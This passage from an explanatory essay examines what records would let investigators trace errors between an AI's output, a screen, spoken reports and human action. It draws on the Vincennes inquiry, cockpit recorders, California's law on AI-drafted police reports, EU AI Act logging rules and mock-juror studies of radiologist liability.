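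| 02:16:10 | Action | Doctor prescribes a blood thinner |

An investigator finds the mismatch by comparing each entry with the one before it. The display matches the output, but the nurse's words don't match the display, because the nurse reported the old scan's result as the new scan's. The doctor heard those words in full and acted on them, so this was a relay error that arose between the screen and the phone call.

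If the nurse's screen had shown only the 22:10 scan, the incident would have been a display fault. It would have been an override if the nurse had said "It's flagged a possible bleed" and the doctor had replied "I've looked, and that's an old scar". Without a display entry, the investigator could not tell a relay error from a display fault.

Even a complete log can't record how people read or understood what was in front of them. The nurse probably read the top line by mistake, but may have read the right line and said the wrong thing. To find out which, somebody would have to ask the nurse at once, as Manzey and his colleagues asked their students. The error over the Díaz goal is harder still to find, because "check complete" was heard exactly as it was said. An investigator would find the mismatch only by also looking at which decision each man thought he was discussing.

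With enough entries like these, a hospital could count its relay errors by comparing displays with reports, without knowing whether the AI was right. To calculate the correcting and corrupting rates, it would also need to find out later which patients had a bleed.

### What the recorders on the Vincennes kept

The Vincennes is a good test of the five items because the inquiry described what the ship had recorded and what it had not.

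The record of the output was excellent. The tapes held two separate measurements of altitude, one from the ship's radar and one from the airliner's transponder. The last transponder reading was 12,900 feet and the radar put the aircraft at 13,500 feet when the missile hit, but both measurements had risen steadily since take-off. The tapes also preserved the rules the ship's computers were applying that morning. Analysts copied everything on the tapes except for less than 1% of one non-critical tape.

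The operators' displays were better recorded than their commanders'. The tapes recorded which aircraft each operator had selected. Selecting an aircraft brought up its details on that operator's read-out, so analysts could work out what the tactical information coordinator's read-out had shown him. The senior officers used a separate display system, whose data the analysts could not extract. According to the Department of Defense findings, nobody could therefore determine what Captain Rogers, Golf Whiskey or the tactical action officer had done at their consoles.

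This gap affects General Crist's criticism that Golf Whiskey could have seen the climb on his read-out. He could have seen it only if he had selected the airliner at the time, and the tapes don't show whether he had. He recalled an altitude of 9,800 feet and said he never saw one above 11,000, so he may well have selected it at some point.

The evidence for the stray military code that led to the F-14 label also rests on testimony, because the main computers never attached the code to the airliner. One air controller testified that he wrote it on his console shortly before the missiles hit. He said he also wrote down the civil code, but as 6675, when the aircraft was sending 6760. A note made at the time is usually better evidence than a memory, but it can still record a misreading.

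The largest gap in the records was in speech. The inquiry lists the circuits that the ship's 19-channel tape recorder was recording. They appear to be radio links to other ships, aircraft and headquarters. A portable recorder taped the military distress frequency. The list does not include Net 15, the internal circuit that carried the reports of a descent. It also does not include Net 16, which the crew also had to use when Net 15 degraded, or Net 12, on which the air tracker said he had announced a descent.

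The rest of the findings support this reading of the list. They quote the radio warnings word for word from tape but rely on witnesses for what people said on the internal circuits. The list of more than 300 exhibits includes tapes and transcripts of radio traffic but none of the internal circuits.

The radio tapes picked up some noise from the room. On one, someone in the background says "hit Standard missile" during a last warning to the airliner, and another caught the sound of the launch. The inquiry's timeline quotes no background remark about a descent, even though the coordinator was reportedly shouting. Another of his messages survived because he sent it by radio, telling the carrier Forrestal that the aircraft was an "Astro", the code word for an F-14.

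Rogers had also placed an officer behind the large screens to keep a timeline, where he could see Golf Whiskey's read-out. This officer was probably the man who called out "possible COMAIR", because the inquiry cites neighbouring pages of testimony for both facts. However, the findings about what people said about altitude in the last minute cite witnesses, not his notes.

The following points therefore depend on what people remembered:

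- the coordinator's exact words about a descent, and when he said them
- who first mentioned an F-14 inside the ship
- what Golf Whiskey told Rogers
- which aircraft the two men had selected on their consoles

A recording of Net 15 could have shown whether listeners mistook the coordinator's ranges for altitudes or he confused the two himself. If he said only "eleven, ten, nine", the error was largely in how listeners understood him, and clearer wording would be the remedy. If he said "altitude ten thousand", he misread or misreported his display.

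By contrast, the tapes record the action to the second, including the turn of the firing key. Fogarty made three recommendations about the Aegis system itself. In one, he asked the Navy to find out why Net 15 had degraded, but he did not propose recording it in any of them.

### Cockpit recorders

Airliners keep a much better record of speech. A cockpit voice recorder captures what the pilots say and, because the cockpit is small, most of what they could have heard. A flight-data recorder stores instrument data and the movements of the controls. Together they cover the instruments' output, the words spoken, the message received and the action taken.

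Flight data recorders do not directly record what the pilots' screens showed. Investigators have to infer the display from the recorded data, as Trimble's team did for the Kegworth crash after testing whether the recorded and displayed values could differ. The inference fails if a screen has frozen, or if nobody knows which page a pilot had selected.

Recorders can also overwrite the evidence. A two-hour cockpit voice recorder keeps only the last two hours of audio, so a relay error made early in a long flight is lost before landing. The Federal Aviation Administration's *25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorder (CVR) Requirement, New Aircraft Production* (2026) extends this to 25 hours on newly built aircraft. FLYING's *FAA Proposes Extending Cockpit Voice Recording to 25 Hours*, published when the change was still a proposal, noted that Europe already had such a rule for new aircraft.

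The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American air accidents, has wanted cameras in cockpits since 2000. At a 2004 hearing described in HeraldNet's *Pilots fight cockpit cameras*, an NTSB investigator said that images would make conclusions about accidents faster and more accurate. By then, the board had also asked for cameras in small aircraft. In *Install Crash Resistant Recorders*, the NTSB also asks for helicopters to have image recorders with their own power supply.

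The FAA, which makes the rules, has not agreed. In March 2020 it said it was not considering a requirement, according to Runway Girl Network. The crash of Air India Flight 171 in June 2025 revived the argument, because some commentators suggested that a pilot had caused the crash deliberately and an Indian pilots' association called the suggestion reckless. The Air Current argued that good cockpit video would have made the investigation shorter and more conclusive.

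A camera aimed at the instrument panel would supply the missing record of what the instruments displayed. At Kegworth, it would have shown the vibration gauge at its maximum, as the pilots could have seen it. It would not have shown whether either pilot noticed the reading, although a wider view might have shown which way they were facing.

### Police reports that an AI drafts

Some police officers now use AI to draft their reports. Axon's Draft One, for example, writes a first version from body-camera recordings, and the officer edits and signs it. If the department deletes the draft and the signed report contains a false statement, nobody can tell whether the statement came from the AI or the officer.

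The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, considers this a deliberate feature of the software. EFF argued that the feature makes it hard to check an officer's claim that the AI is to blame for part of a report. An officer who honestly copied the AI's mistake also has no way to prove it.

California's governor signed Senate Bill 524 on 10 October 2025. According to Gov1's *Calif. passes transparency requirements for police use of generative AI report writing*, California was the first American state to make officers disclose publicly that AI had drafted a report, and the disclosure must appear on every page. No draft counts as the officer's own statement, but departments must keep the first one for as long as they keep the official report, according to the digest in GovBuddy's *SB 524*.

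An analysis by the California Legislature defines the first draft as the initial document that AI alone produced, and the official report as the final version that the officer signs. An investigator needs to compare the two to trace a false sentence. The AI wrote the sentence if it is in the first draft, but if it appears only in the signed report, either a person or a later AI revision added it.

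The law also requires an audit trail. LCW's *SB 524 Creates Recordkeeping Requirements for AI-Assisted Police Reports*, a law firm's summary, says the trail must identify who used the AI, who edited the report and any footage the software used. The summary also says that departments must keep every draft, whereas the legislative digest mentions only the first. If a department kept only the first and last versions, the trail could list three editors without showing which of them introduced the error.

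The footage is particularly useful because people can check the AI's output against it. In a California State Senate press release, Kate Chatfield of the California Public Defenders Association warns that police narratives often become "the default truth" even when they contain errors. A defence lawyer who has the recording, the AI's draft and the signed report can trace a disputed sentence through all three.

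The file retained under the law does not show how much of the draft the officer saw. An officer who signs a long draft without scrolling down has seen only the first page, but the file would look the same as if the officer had read it all. The law also concerns AI that helps to write reports, so it probably would not have applied to the Detroit detective who wrote, in his own words, that face recognition "came back with a hit".

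### The EU's logging rules

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Article 19 requires the company that supplies a system to keep the logs it controls, and Article 26 puts a similar duty on the organisation that uses the system. Both must keep the logs for at least six months, or longer if the system's purpose calls for it, unless other laws provide otherwise.

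None of the three articles applies yet. The 2026 amendments postpone the first three sections of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, which contain all three, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Like Article 14, all three will apply to stand-alone high-risk systems from December 2027 and to AI inside other products from August 2028, according to the Council of the EU's *Timeline*. The December 2027 date is 16 months after the original date given in Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

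The logs will mainly describe the system. They should help show when it ran and whether something went wrong inside it, but Article 12 doesn't require a copy of each user's screen or a record of what the user then told someone else. The article requires more for remote biometric identification, including some face searches. Those logs must at least record when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, the input that led to a match, and who verified the result.

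In the Robert Williams case, such a log would have included the image examiner's name and the still from the shop. The minimum list does not mention the other candidates or their scores, so the log might not have shown that Williams came ninth. A six-month retention period would also have been too short. Police ran the search in March 2019 and arrested Williams ten months later, by which time the state police could have lawfully deleted the log.

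The table compares how much each of these practices would preserve.

| | Output | Display | Words | Received | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vincennes recorders | Yes | Operators only | Radio only | Not inside the ship | Yes |
| Airliner data and voice recorders | Yes | By inference | Yes | Mostly | Yes |
| The same, with a cockpit camera | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Yes |
| California's law on AI drafts | First draft | No | Signed report | Signed report | No |
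| EU AI Act minimum | Partly | No | No | No | No |

### Privacy and staff resistance

The people recorded have good reasons to worry. Some pilots fear that employers or the regulator could use cockpit recordings to punish minor infractions or take away their certificates, according to FLYING. The Air Line Pilots Association, the largest American pilots' union, has called cockpit video an invasion of privacy. According to FlightGlobal, it has also said that images provide "imprecise" information and that investigators already have the tools they need. The FAA gave privacy and security as its reasons for not requiring cameras.

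Saving the numbers and symbols sent to each screen, instead of filming the cockpit, would partly address this. The recording would contain no faces, and the numbers would be exact. But a camera would be better at revealing glare or a frozen screen, because the saved data would show only what the computer sent.

Speech is harder to protect because an investigator needs the actual words. The best available safeguard is to strictly limit who may listen and when. American law requires the NTSB to protect the privacy of cockpit voice recordings. An employer could similarly agree to open a log only after someone is harmed, and to remove names before counting routine errors.

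Without such limits, recording could make reports worse. If a manager might have replayed every doubtful remark, the officer who jumped up and said "possible COMAIR" would have had reason to keep quiet. But recordings protect people too. The Díaz audio was Darren England's best defence against the charge of cheating.

### Storage and tampering

When the NTSB first proposed cockpit video, the equipment was large, heavy and expensive, and opponents soon dismissed the idea as impractical. The International Federation of Airworthiness considers that argument almost obsolete because cameras and storage have become much smaller and cheaper.

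Text takes up even less room than video. Suppose a control room saves two kilobytes of screen content every second from each of 20 screens:

2 kB × 86,400 seconds × 20 screens = about 3.5 gigabytes a day

A year of this logging would take about 1.3 terabytes, which fits on one ordinary hard drive. Searching the log and keeping it secure would probably cost much more than storing it.

A log is also of little use if someone can change it without being detected. The Navy sent the Vincennes tapes by courier under a chain of custody, a record of everyone who handled them, and the laboratory signed for them on 6 July. For a digital log, software can calculate a short code from each entry and the previous entry's code. Altering an entry then changes its code and every later one, so the alteration will show if an outside body holds a copy of the latest code.

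This method detects changes to entries, but it can't correct an entry that was false from the start or add one that nobody made. Where possible, the log should therefore record directly from the screens and microphones rather than rely on people to fill in entries afterwards.

### Fear of liability

Organisations may also avoid keeping complete logs because they fear the logs could help someone sue them. An experiment with mock jurors suggests this fear has some basis.

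Bernstein and colleagues asked 1,334 American adults to judge a radiologist whom a patient was suing for missing an abnormality on a scan. The abnormality was a brain bleed in one case and a lung cancer in the other, as Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) and other summaries explain. The researchers varied whether an AI had also examined the scan and whether it had found the abnormality. *AI radiology reduces errors and transparency reduces lawsuits*, an article by AZmed, which sells AI for radiology, gives the shares of participants who held the radiologist liable.

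| | AI found it | AI also missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Brain bleed | 72.9% | 50.0% |
| Lung cancer | 78.7% | 63.5% |

The radiologist made the same mistake in both columns. A record that the AI had found the bleed raised the share of people who blamed the radiologist by about 23 percentage points. A hospital's lawyer could reasonably conclude that not keeping the AI's output is safer.

Radiologists might instead protect themselves by accepting whatever the AI flags. That would avoid a record of disagreement with the AI, but it would also encourage automation bias and could send many healthy patients for further tests.

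When the researchers told participants that half of the AI's positive findings were false, the share who blamed the radiologist for missing the bleed fell from 72.9% to 48.8%, about the same as when the AI had also missed it. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* also reports that people judged less harshly when given error rates. Recording the system's version and known error rate with the finding would therefore be fairer to the radiologist than recording the finding alone.

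Penn State's *How AI-integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes a 2026 follow-up in which the same researchers tested different ways of fitting the AI into the radiologist's routine. Perceived liability was lower with a double read, in which the radiologist interprets the scan before and after seeing the AI's result. A double read would also improve the log by recording the radiologist's opinion before the AI could influence it.

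Participants reacted individually to short written cases, whereas real jurors hear evidence from both sides and discuss it. According to AJMC (2026), the follow-up can't predict what would happen in real cases, and nobody knows whether a double read would help when the AI misses the abnormality. The radiologists in the experiments gave their own opinions, so the results don't show how a jury would treat a nurse who misreported an AI's finding over the phone.

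Deleting the log would be risky. Courts can penalise a party that destroys evidence it had a duty to keep, and a hospital without a log can't defend a nurse who passed on the result correctly. The hospital is better protected if doctors record a brief reason whenever they reject the AI's finding. This takes a few seconds and would let an investigator distinguish a considered override from a result that nobody read.
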